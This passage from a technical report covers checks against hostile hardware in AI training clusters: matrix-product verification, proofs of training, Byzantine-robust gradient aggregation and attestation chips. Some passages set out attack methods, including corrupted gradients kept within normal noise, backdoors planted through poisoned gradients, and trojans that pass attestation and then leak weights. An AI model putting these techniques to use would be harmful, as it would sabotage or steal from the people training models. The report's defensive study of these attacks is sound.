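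The verifier queries the prover using a method called sum-check. Suppose the prover has to add up g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy for all four combinations of x and y being 0 or 1. The correct total is 9, but the prover claims 10.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x that already adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The correct formula is 7x + 1, which gives 1 and 8 and so adds up to 9. To support its claim of 10, the prover has to send a false one, such as 8x + 1.
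2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The false formula gives 41 and the correct one 36, so the prover now has to defend 41.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y with x set to 5. The correct one is 16y + 10, but the prover has to send something like 21y + 10, which gives 10 and 31.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4. The false formula gives 94. The verifier calculates g(5, 4) = 74 itself and rejects the claim.

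Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a cheating prover avoids detection only if the verifier's random number is the crossing point. This is extremely unlikely if the verifier chooses from a huge range. Each entry of a matrix product is also a sum, so the same method can check matrix products and, layer by layer, a whole network.

Wahby and colleagues designed hardware for both the trusted chip (the verifier) and the fast, untrusted chip (the prover). The pair outperformed the trusted chip working alone only if the prover's manufacturing technology was more than a decade ahead of the verifier's and the task had tens of thousands of suitable arithmetic operations. Under those conditions, the gain was two- to threefold on one large task. The overhead compared with using the fast chip unchecked remained very high. The prover also had to be isolated from everything except the verifier,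 perhaps with a separate power supply, which would be difficult for an accelerator that must exchange data with thousands of others.

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) adapted the method to trained neural networks of three and four layers. Producing the proof added about 5 percent to the server's work, and checking it was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network. The proof for a batch of 2,048 inputs took less than 8 kilobytes of communication. The verifier needs the weights and inputs but not the intermediate matrices, which avoids most of the data movement that Freivalds' check requires. However, the network must use whole numbers and an activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) that squares its input, and standard transformers do neither.

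In *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), a protected area of an Intel CPU sent each matrix product to an untrusted GPU, verified the result with Freivalds' check, and did the nonlinear steps itself. Those steps were about 1.5 percent of the computation in VGG16, an image recognition network. The system processed 6 to 20 times as many images as the protected CPU could alone in the same time. But an unchecked GPU was at least 50 times faster than the protected CPU, so checking slowed the GPU by a factor of at least 2.5. The system also had to move more than 50 megabytes between the two chips for each VGG16 image.

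Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, even though the backward pass consists of similar matrix products. Their system converts all numbers to integers, which is harder in training because the weights vary more in size. It also saves work by multiplying the weights by the secret vector once and reusing the result, but in training the result can't be reused across batches because the weights change after each one.

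### Allowing for rounding in transformers

With floating-point numbers, A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even if the accelerator computes correctly, so the checker has to accept differences within a small tolerance. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured Freivalds' check with ten vectors on several GPUs. On an Nvidia H100, the check took 1.06 percent as long as the product itself for n = 16,384 with 32-bit numbers, and 2.69 percent for n = 32,768 with bfloat16. For n = 1,024, it took almost twice as long as the product. The same GPU did the product and the check, so these figures measure running time, not protection against a hostile chip. In a test that altered single entries, the check missed all errors up to half its tolerance and caught all errors at least 1.5 times its tolerance.

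*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a variant with normally distributed random numbers to check attention on an untrusted GPU. It sets the tolerance by measuring honest GPUs. In case C, the operator may not have an honest GPU of that type, and a trojan could add noise during the measurement to make the tolerance too wide. Setting the tolerance with a slow emulator on another processor would be safer.

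*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer-by-layer interactive proof can work when both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. The verifier always accepts an honest prover's result within a small distance of the exact answer, and very probably rejects any result beyond a larger distance. A number of digits roughly proportional to the number of layers is enough for this. The paper reports no measurements on a neural network, but its result removes one of the main reasons that such proofs require integers.

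### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing private data such as the weights. Even a hostile chip can't produce a convincing proof of a false result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than running a finished model, because training is far longer and each step depends on the previous ones.

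The best current measurements are in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and cover proofs for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original model unchanged. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens of text and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens, which is 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Verifying the proof took another 12 to 40 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds to prove a step and milliseconds to verify it, but in a different setup.

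Much of the overhead comes from number formats. Accelerators are fast at 8- and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs often need 256-bit numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model requires about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the prover can fit the work on a GPU only by handling one layer at a time.

At 11,100 times the computation of an ordinary step, proving one step in 10,000 would take more computation than the training run itself. Full training would probably take even more to prove, because all the weights change. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished checkpoint reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor, rather than proving individual steps. Xia and colleagues list a time of 131 seconds for the covered parts of such a test on a 13-billion-parameter model. The time doesn't depend on the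 length of the training run, but the test wouldn't reveal a hidden behavior that the auditor's text doesn't trigger.

A cluster operator rarely needs these proofs, because the operator already has the weights and can use Freivalds' check. The proofs are more useful to outside auditors. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that an auditor who has only a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights can't run Freivalds' check.

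Recording fingerprints during training and checking a random sample later takes less computation. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that does this by repeating the sampled parts on trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 percent, and for a 14-billion-parameter model it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples. An operator without trusted accelerators could have the original accelerators repeat the sampled parts and send the matrices to a separate chip for checking.

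### What a correct product does not guarantee

An accelerator could multiply correctly but use the wrong matrices, for example by replacing the training text or an earlier layer's output. The checker therefore has to confirm that each verified result is the one the next step uses, and compare the training data with a trusted copy or fingerprint.

The checker also has to repeat the nonlinear steps, such as the activation functions and the softmax in attention, which turns scores into proportions. This work grows with the number of values, as it does for Freivalds' check, so a checker that already has the matrices can usually do it.

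Errors can also arise when the network adds up the gradients. Since addition is linear, a random vector can check this step too. A trusted checker at each replica computes the dot product of that replica's gradient with the same secret vector. The sum of these dot products should equal the dot product of the total gradient with that vector, apart from rounding. This tests the addition but not whether the individual gradients are correct.

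The optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight updates, needs a separate check. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight. These averages and a precise copy of the weights, at four bytes per number, take up 4.9 terabytes for a 405-billion-parameter model. Each of the 2,048 accelerators in one replica holds a share of these values. The values in each share before and after an update total 4.7 gigabytes, which a 50 GB/s link can carry in about 95 milliseconds. This transfer time is acceptable because the check happens only once per training step.

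None of these checks keeps the weights secret. *Slalom* can hide a model's inputs from the GPU by adding random numbers r to an input x. The GPU computes (x + r)W, where W is the weight matrix, and the trusted chip subtracts rW, which it calculated beforehand. In training, the trusted chip would have to recalculate rW after every weight update, which would cancel most of the computational savings, and the GPU would still have W in plaintext.

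## Combining gradients when some accelerators return corrupted ones

A cluster can add its replicas' gradients correctly and still get a wrong result if one of the gradients is corrupted. To limit the damage, an operator can replace the sum with a rule that restricts how much any one gradient can change the result. Researchers call this Byzantine-robust aggregation, after the Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave arbitrarily, including by sending wrong values that look plausible.

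Unlike repeated computation, most of these rules don't require the cluster to do any work twice. Each worker (the literature's term for whatever contributes one gradient) processes different text. Healthy chips of different types also don't have to agree bit for bit, because rounding usually changes a gradient far less than switching to different text does.

### One false gradient among five

An average gives a single bad worker complete control, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove. If n workers send gradients V₁ to Vₙ and the last worker wants the average to be U, it sends

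Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

and the honest gradients cancel out. Suppose a model has only two weights. Workers A to D are honest, and their gradients average (10.5, 20.75). Worker E is hostile and wants the average to be (−10, −20), which points almost exactly the other way.

| Worker | Gradient | Squared distances to its two nearest neighbors | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 21) | 5 and 5 | 10 |
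| B | (12, 20) | 5 and 10 | 15 |
| C | (9, 19) | 5 and 10 | 15 |
| D | (11, 23) | 5 and 10 | 15 |
| E | (−92, −183) | 51,005 and 52,020 | 103,025 |

The mean of the five is (−10, −20), the result E's gradient was designed to produce. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each weight separately and takes the middle one. For the first weight the values are −92, 9, 10, 11 and 12, so the median is 10. For the second it is 20. The result, (10, 20), is close to the honest average, although no worker sent that gradient.

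Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one whole gradient. It scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its nearest neighbors (two in this example) and picks the one with the lowest score, which here is A's.

With two bad workers out of five, the median gradient can have the wrong sign. In a one-weight example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two bad ones send −4 and −2, so the median is −0.1. The median can't leave the range of the honest values, but that range includes values with the wrong sign when the gradient is small compared with its noise.

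### How many bad workers each rule tolerates

Let f be the number of bad workers among n. For each worker's gradient, Krum adds up the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other gradients. The proof that it works requires n ≥ 2f + 3. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.

Centered clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from an estimate v, usually the result of the previous step, and updates it using all the gradients xᵢ:

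v ← v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

The rule uses a gradient unchanged if it is within distance τ of v. If it is farther away, the rule scales down its difference from v so that the length is τ. No worker can therefore move the result by more than τ/n. In the example above, with v = (10, 20) and τ = 5, worker E moves the result by 1 instead of more than 40.

| Rule | Condition | Most bad workers out of 16 |
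|---|---|---|
| Mean | f = 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 7 |
| Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | 6 |
| Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 3 |
| Centered clipping | n ≥ 10f in the proof | 1 |

These limits depend partly on the proofs. Centered clipping has worked in experiments with far more than 10 percent bad workers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly altered Krum tolerates any number below half, which means up to 7 of 16 workers. No rule can tolerate half, because there would be no way to tell which half was honest.

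Staying within a limit doesn't guarantee a good gradient. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) compare a rule's worst squared error with S, the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their own mean. If f of the n workers are bad, the worst case under any rule is at least f/(n − 2f) times S. With 16 workers, that is 0.07 S for one bad worker, 0.83 S for five and 1.5 S for six. For comparison, picking one honest gradient at random would give an average error of S. For Krum with six bad workers, their bounds put the worst case between 2.3 S and 14.6 S.

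Krum's original proof also assumes that the true gradient is long compared with the noise, which is the typical distance between an honest worker's gradient and the true one. The true gradient must be about 6 times as long as the noise when one of 16 workers is bad, and about 20 times as long when six are, according to Blanchard and colleagues' formula. Each worker can reduce its noise by processing more text per step, but cutting the noise to a twentieth takes 400 times as much text.

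Some rules harm training even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the other digits were rarer still. The coordinate-wise median and Krum treated the gradients from rare digits as outliers, so the model learned only the two common digits and got at most 75 percent of the answers right. Trimmed mean and centered clipping didn't have this problem. Each worker processed only one image per step, which exaggerates the effect, but a language model's training text also has many rare subjects and languages that an operator would want the model to learn.

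### Errors small enough to pass as noise

An attacker who knows that the operator uses such a rule has no reason to send enormous gradients. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, describe an attack in which the bad workers all send the same slightly wrong values:

1. They pool their own honest results and estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each weight.
2. They calculate how many honest workers they need on their side for a majority: s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
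3. They find the largest shift z for which about s honest workers will probably lie even farther from the mean. In a normal distribution, this means that a share (n − s)/n of the values lies below μ + zσ.
4. They all send μ + zσ for every weight.

The shifted value then becomes the median, because enough honest workers lie beyond it. z is 1.75 with 24 bad workers out of 50, and about 0.89 with 6 out of 16. Krum fails because each honest gradient differs randomly from the mean in every weight, and these differences add up to a large distance in a model with many weights. The false gradient differs only a little in each weight, so it can look more typical than any honest one.

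In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, a fifth of the workers shifted their values by one standard deviation. The model's accuracy fell by 66 percent under Krum, 52 percent under Bulyan and 45 percent under a trimmed mean, but by only 28 percent under plain averaging. Averaging did better because it dilutes small errors, though it would fail completely against one large error.

The same method can plant a backdoor. With 12 bad workers out of 51, a digit classifier learned to classify almost any image with a bright square in one corner as a zero. This happened under all three robust rules, and accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. These networks had about a million parameters or fewer, so the numbers may not apply to language models. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a similar weakness with ten workers, where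 Krum chose the malicious worker's update in 26 of 40 steps.

This attack would be harder to carry out with a hardware trojan than with software. The compromised workers have to exchange results with each other in every step before they submit their gradients, and that traffic could reveal them. A trojan might instead estimate the mean and spread from its own earlier gradients, but less accurately.

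Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule that ignores earlier steps can leave an error that never disappears, however long training continues. Their solution is to have each worker send a running average of its own gradients, called worker momentum:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) gᵢ + β mᵢ

Here gᵢ is the new gradient. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. Honest noise points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out, so its standard deviation falls to just under a quarter of its single-step value. A constant shift of 0.89 standard deviations, which was hidden in the noise of a single step, doesn't cancel out and is now nearly four standard deviations from the honest mean. The attacker has to make the shift much smaller to keep it hidden.

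In tests with an image classifier and 25 workers, five of which returned corrupted gradients, centered clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. For a 405-billion-parameter model, each replica would need another 1.6 terabytes of memory at four bytes per value. That is 0.8 gigabytes on each of 2,048 accelerators, which is small enough to be practical.

The defense assumes that the same workers stay bad. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method can be sure to converge if the set of bad workers can change at every step, so an attacker with tampered chips in many replicas could gain by switching which ones return corrupted gradients. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) calls momentum the leading approach but points out that a worker's past corrupted gradients can still affect its momentum average after it starts returning correct ones. An operator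 who replaces a bad server should therefore reset that replica's average.

### Redundant gradients with an exact answer

An operator can remove false gradients completely by repeating work. One scheme in *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1. Every worker in a group computes the gradient for the same text, and the system uses the majority result. As long as at most f workers in each group are bad, the finished model is identical to one trained without an attack. Small errors don't help the attacker, because the vote rejects any deviation from the majority.

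Tolerating f bad workers this way requires 2f + 1 times the computation, which is three times as much for one bad worker and 13 times as much for six. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme with the same guarantee can use less.

That figure assumes the bad workers could be anywhere. An operator who expects tampering to affect only one supplier's chips can spread each supplier's chips across the groups. For example, 15 replicas could be split into five groups of three, with one replica from each of three suppliers in every group. If one supplier's chips are hostile, all five of its replicas may return corrupted gradients, but the other two replicas in each group will outvote them. Tolerating five bad replicas then takes three times the computation of an unreplicated run, instead of eleven times. Rounding is again the difficulty, because a vote among different types of accelerator needs either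 a tolerance or software that forces identical results.

### When each worker has 2,048 accelerators

Most of these experiments gave each worker a complete copy of a small model, but in a frontier cluster a worker is a whole replica. If one of the 2,048 GPUs in a Llama replica returns a false activation, tensor parallelism mixes it into the results of neighboring GPUs, and pipeline parallelism passes it to later layers. The error may have spread through the replica's entire gradient before the replicas combine their gradients, so a robust rule can only limit or reject the whole replica's contribution. Aljbab and Barrak (2026) found a similar dependence in *FAILBENCH*, where crashing a single worker in eight-GPU runs stopped both tensor- and pipeline-parallel training.

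Large replicas also mean few workers. The Llama run had eight, and with that number Krum tolerates only two bad ones. If one accelerator in a thousand is faulty, 87 percent of replicas of that size contain at least one faulty accelerator. Accidental errors are still manageable because they rarely occur in many replicas at once. But an attacker with eight tampered accelerators, one in each replica, could corrupt every gradient in the same step.

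Robust rules need the individual gradients, while an ordinary all-reduce delivers only their sum. Suppose the cluster has 16 replicas, and each accelerator holds a slice of the gradient of about 396 megabytes, as in the Llama example. The accelerators that hold the same slice can combine it in different ways:

| Method | Data each accelerator receives | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce, which gives only the sum | 742 MB | 15 ms |
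| Every accelerator collects all 16 versions of its slice | 5.9 GB | 119 ms |
| Each accelerator combines one-sixteenth of the slice for all 16 | 742 MB | 15 ms |

The last method lets the operator use a median, a trimmed mean or clipping without extra traffic. Krum also needs the distances between whole gradients, but the accelerators can calculate these piece by piece and add them up, exchanging only 120 numbers per accelerator. However, a hostile accelerator can return a false result for the part it combines, whatever the rule. Collecting all the versions avoids this because every accelerator applies the rule itself, but it requires eight times the traffic. Neither method works with switches that add up gradients, or with masks that reveal only the total.

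### Tests on language models

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes how to split the combining among workers and still catch a dishonest one. Each worker first publishes a hash of its gradient. The worker combining each part then applies centered clipping to it and publishes a hash of the result. After these hashes are published, the workers jointly draw a random vector. Each worker computes the clipped difference between its gradient and the result, and publishes the dot product of that difference with the random vector. If the combining was done honestly, these numbers add up to zero. As in Freivalds' check, a cheater would have to predict the random vector to pass.

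Randomly chosen validators also recompute other workers' gradients instead of computing their own. If a validator reports that a gradient is false, all the workers recompute it and ban the worker that sent it or, if the gradient was correct, the validator. The added traffic depends on the number of workers, not on the size of the model.

Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 16 workers, seven of them malicious. With two validators per step, which took up an eighth of the computation, the model recovered from every attack they tried, including small coordinated errors. The workers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps. The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 16 machines with seven malicious ones and a single validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less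 time than restarting from scratch would have taken. The researchers left the small-error attack out of this test because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce in every step. Without an attack, the defense raised the loss by at most 1.3 percent.

The method assumes that most workers are honest and that honest workers can reproduce each other's gradients exactly. A validator with the same trojan as the accelerator it checks could therefore confirm a false gradient. Banning a worker that has 2,048 accelerators also removes all of them from training, so a cluster operator would want to find the chip responsible first.

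*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifier computers between the pipeline stages to catch errors before they reach the gradients. Each verifier keeps running averages of the activations and gradients that pass through it. It compares each new message with the average on four measures, including distance and the share of values with the opposite sign, and flags unusual messages. It bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation, or after five milder violations.

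The main test used a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on 128 workers, arranged as eight replicas with 16 stages each. Two of the eight workers at each stage were malicious. Without verifiers, false activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 11.76, depending on the attack. With verifiers, the loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84. But the verifiers failed to detect any of the workers that flipped the signs of their gradients, and the loss rose to between 3.89 and 3.99.

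When three of the eight workers in each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, SENTINEL detected 92 percent of the malicious workers, and the loss was 3.83. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 workers, it detected 69 percent, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Duplicating all the work would have caught every attacker but halved the training speed.

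Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran SENTINEL together with Krum and Bulyan, and the model still trained almost normally. This shows that the methods are compatible, but it didn't test Krum against an attack because the attackers tampered only with pipeline traffic. Three bad workers out of eight would have exceeded the number Krum can tolerate.

SENTINEL needs an honest majority at every stage and a warm-up of about 1,000 steps without attacks. A trojan could stay inactive during the warm-up and then attack on every accelerator at once. The verifiers also must read the activations, so an operator who encrypts traffic between accelerators would have to give them the keys. SENTINEL looks for disruption of training, and the researchers leave the problem of backdoors to other work.

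### Sixteen replicas from one, two or three suppliers

In a cluster with 16 replicas, each using accelerators from only one supplier, Krum tolerates up to six bad replicas. Tolerating f bad replicas requires at least 2f + 3 replicas in total, so six requires 15 and seven would require 17.

| Source of the accelerators | Replicas from each supplier | Replicas at risk from one compromise | Within Krum's limit |
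|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 16 | 16 | No |
| Two suppliers | 8 and 8 | 8 | No |
| Three suppliers with separate foundries | 6, 5 and 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Three suppliers that share a foundry | 6, 5 and 5 | 16 | No |

No robust rule is enough if the operator divides the replicas evenly between two suppliers. An uneven division, such as ten and six, protects against tampering by the smaller supplier but lets the larger one control the combined gradient. Using two suppliers can still help the operator detect an attack, because a persistent difference between their gradients is a reason to stop training and investigate, even if nobody knows which supplier's gradients are wrong.

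With three suppliers, the guarantee holds only if the operator keeps different suppliers' accelerators in separate replicas. If every replica contained some chips from each supplier, one hostile supplier could corrupt all 16 gradients. A supplier could also falsify values after Krum has run. If each replica's accelerators combine one-sixteenth of the gradient, the supplier with six replicas handles 37.5 percent of the values. The operator therefore also needs either to use the random-vector check of Gorbunov and colleagues or to let every accelerator do its own combining, which takes eight times the traffic.

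Even then, six bad replicas out of 16 leave the operator in a poor position, because the worst-case error is large and a patient attacker can keep the corruption within the normal noise in the gradients. Worker momentum makes the corruption harder to hide, provided the bad replicas are the same ones throughout training, as they would be here. The operator would also have to find three comparable types of accelerator to buy.

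A foundry that makes all three types could compromise all 16 replicas, although it would have to alter three different designs. If it altered only one, the number of hostile replicas would stay within Krum's limit. If it altered two, at least ten replicas would be hostile, and a robust rule could then reject the honest gradients as outliers. To guard against such a foundry, the operator needs a check that works even when most accelerators are hostile, such as Freivalds' check run on a chip made elsewhere.

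## Using separate security chips to vouch for accelerators

Many accelerators, network cards and switches come with a root of trust, a small security circuit or chip that holds keys and checks what firmware the device runs. It can sign a statement about the device's identity and firmware, a process called attestation. The operator can then withhold the model's decryption keys from any device without a valid statement, and RAND's highest security levels rely on this. Attestation works well against altered firmware, and firmware is easier to alter than silicon. But it doesn't test the circuits that do the arithmetic, so an accelerator with a hardware trojan can pass.

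### A measured boot, step by step

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. Its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a measured boot, in which the device hashes each piece of firmware before running it. The steps below follow an accelerator that contains Caliptra, and each one includes what a hostile accelerator could still do.

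1. The root of trust starts. Caliptra is among the first circuits to run after power-on, and its first code is in read-only memory that no update can change. It reads a scrambled device secret from fuses, which hold data permanently, and unscrambles it with a key that is part of the circuit. The foundry has the layout of that circuit, so someone there could in principle extract the key, or make the secrets guessable with a weak random number generator.

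2. The device hashes the next firmware. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the hash, but a hardware trojan can leave the firmware alone. A hostile accelerator could also supply a false hash. In the simpler of Caliptra's two modes, the accelerator's own boot code calculates the hashes and passes them to Caliptra. The specification lists false measurements from the host chip as a threat and gives no countermeasure. In the other mode, Caliptra checks the firmware itself, but the accelerator could still run something else.

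3. Caliptra derives an identity key. It mixes the hash into its current secret with HMAC, a keyed hash function: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, H(F₁) ‖ d). Here s₀ is the current secret, F₁ is the firmware, and d records security settings such as whether debugging is on. Caliptra generates a key pair from s₁ and repeats the process for the next piece of firmware. Altered firmware therefore can't use the approved version's key. But Caliptra gets d from the surrounding chip, which could report that debugging is off when it is on.

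4. Caliptra signs a report. A remote verifier sends a random number, and Caliptra signs it together with the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. A hostile accelerator that loaded the approved firmware has no need to forge anything, because the report is true.

5. The verifier checks the report. It traces the signing key's certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. It can also reject old firmware with known flaws. The report contains no information about the transistors, so a trojan gives the verifier nothing to notice.

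6. A key service releases the model key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report includes a temporary public key. The service encrypts the model key with it, so that only the device with the matching private key can read the model key. A hostile accelerator can now decrypt the weights, and it is free to leak them, corrupt the training run or shut down when its trigger arrives.

In case C, every accelerator of the tampered type passes the check. Each valid report confirms only that the manufacturer's chip loaded the manufacturer's firmware, so reports from 16,384 of these accelerators are no better evidence about the silicon than a report from one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list flaws planted through a vendor's supply chain as a risk of such systems.

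They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when someone needs to decrypt a model. This is less practical in training, because a large cluster may restart from a checkpoint every day. The service can still log every request and reject any that doesn't match a known restart.

### Inside the accelerator or beside it

Google's Titan is a separate chip on the circuit board. It can serve a CPU, a board controller or an AI accelerator, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. It sits between the processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's boot firmware. At power-on, Titan holds the processor in reset while it checks its own memory and firmware and then verifies the signature on the processor's firmware. The processor can read the flash and start only after these checks. Google records each Titan's public key in a database during manufacturing, so a counterfeit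 swapped in later has no entry there.

Titan communicates with the processor over a fairly slow bus. Someone with access to the board could insert a device that shows Titan the approved firmware and gives the processor a different version. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that a root of trust inside the processor is harder to bypass this way. But the same foundry makes that root of trust and the rest of the chip, so an attacker who can alter the arithmetic units can also alter the root of trust that vouches for them.

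Google uses both Caliptra, which is built into processors, and Titan, a separate chip on the board. Microsoft (2025) also lists Caliptra alongside a separate platform root of trust. Google designed this combination mainly to protect against rogue insiders and outside hackers. It would help against a hostile foundry only if different foundries made the processor and the Titan chip.

### Versions and confirmed adoption in 2026

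CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a project presentation, dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. Version 2.1 followed in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the developers were preparing talks on version 2.2, which can load firmware over USB (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). The Caliptra block is small, with 1.64 million logic gates according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). Assuming four transistors per gate and excluding its memory, the block has about one fifty-thousandth as many transistors as a Rubin GPU.

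It is hard to confirm which accelerators contain Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no products. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, which looks ahead to 2026, noted that no vendor had yet announced a product line with it. Google's documentation mentions Caliptra in CPUs, GPUs and TPUs without naming models. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy's *Ironwood* (2025) describes an integrated root of trust in Google's Ironwood TPU but doesn't identify it as Caliptra.

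AMD's MI455X accelerator has a silicon root of trust and supports SPDM, the standard protocol for requesting signed reports, according to Jon Peddie Research. AMD (2026) doesn't mention Caliptra in its July 2026 announcement. Axiado does name a product, a control chip for servers that includes Caliptra.

Nvidia has its own roots of trust. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation support in the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 data processing unit and the NVLink 6 switch chip. Its *Switch System Attestation View* describes separate roots of trust that measure the firmware of the switch chips and the board controller in the switch trays of GB200 racks.

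| Root of trust | Position | Designer | Confirmed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Block inside a larger chip | Open project founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Google's processors, without model names; Axiado's control chip |
| Titan | Mostly a separate chip | Google | Google's servers, network equipment and peripherals |
| OpenTitan | Separate chip in the first product | Open project maintained by lowRISC, a nonprofit | Chromebooks |
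| Nvidia's own | Inside some chips and beside others | Nvidia | Network cards, data processing units and switches |

OpenTitan reached the market most recently. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first chip, made by Nuvoton, was shipping in Chromebooks. At the time, Google expected to deploy OpenTitan in its data centers later that year.

### What open source code can show

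Anyone can search a published design for mistakes and back doors. The OpenTitan project runs more than 40,000 tests on its design every night, and outside firms review Caliptra. None of this work examines the chips a foundry makes from the design. Caliptra's specification excludes foundry integration, physical design, testing after manufacture and any attack that involves opening the chip's package.

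Publishing a design could help a hostile foundry, which would no longer have to work out what each part of the circuit does. Caliptra's developers also want chipmakers to use the code unchanged, so an attacker who finds a good place to tamper could reuse much of that work on several companies' chips. Open code still seems better, because a capable state may be able to obtain a closed design anyway, while independent reviewers usually can't.

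The benefit is larger for a separate chip, because the buyer can choose who makes it. Google points out that anyone may manufacture OpenTitan. A small chip from an older factory is also easier to inspect, as the Ruhr University Bochum experiment suggested, though inspectors could still miss changes to the dopants. They would also need the final layout files, which the open source code doesn't include.

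### What a separate chip can control

A trustworthy security chip adds little if it only collects reports from a hostile accelerator. It is more useful if it controls something the accelerator needs.

If the security chip controls the firmware storage, the accelerator gets approved code at every boot and can't save changes to it. An attacker who gets in through a back door then has to break in again after each restart, but a hardware trojan survives restarts because it is built into the silicon.

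A security chip that controls an accelerator's reset signal can keep the accelerator from starting until the operator approves it. However, the accelerator's own circuits carry out the reset, and a foundry could have altered them to ignore the signal. The security chip can still stop such an accelerator by cutting its power, but it needs its own power supply and control lines so that a hostile chip can't disable it first. Google's boards give its Titan security chip dedicated power components and reset signals, and Google's latest designs can rebuild an entire machine's firmware from one working Titan.

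A separate chip's most useful control is over encryption keys. In the Llama example, each accelerator holds 1/2,048 of a replica's state. If the operator encrypts each slice of a checkpoint with a different key, and a separate chip gives each accelerator only the key for its own slice, one hostile accelerator can't decrypt the whole file. In case C, the accelerators together still have every key. A separate chip could also issue the keys for link encryption. By contrast, a Caliptra working group has a design in which Caliptra is the only source of keys for link and memory encryption on its host chip. This would simplify key management, but it would leave all those keys on silicon from the accelerator's foundry.

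No separate chip of this size can monitor the accelerator's computation. Ironwood's memory moves up to 7.3 terabytes per second. A security chip on a 50-megabyte-per-second bus could read less than a hundred-thousandth of that, and much of the data never leaves the accelerator's die. The security chip therefore can't detect an incorrect matrix product or model weights hidden in ordinary traffic. The operator needs algebraic checks to catch incorrect products and output caps to limit how much weight data can leak.

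### Stolen and forged attestation keys

An attestation report can't be trusted if the key that signed it has been stolen. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue attached a device to the memory connection of current server CPUs and extracted attestation keys from machines that had passed verification as fully up to date. The equipment cost less than $1,000. With the stolen keys, they could run GPU workloads outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation. Intel (2025) responded that its protections don't cover this type of physical attack.

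Security guards make such attacks harder, because the attacker has to reach the machine. An operator can also register each device's key on arrival and accept reports only over the cluster's internal network, so a stolen key is less useful elsewhere. A root of trust that keeps its keys in its own internal memory, as Titan can, doesn't expose them on a memory connection.

Keys can also leak before delivery. Caliptra has two 16-byte slots for random values that the owner adds after purchase, and the device derives a new identity key from them. Someone who copied the original secret at the factory can't calculate this key. The method assumes that nobody can read the new values afterward, so it doesn't protect against a trojan that leaks them.

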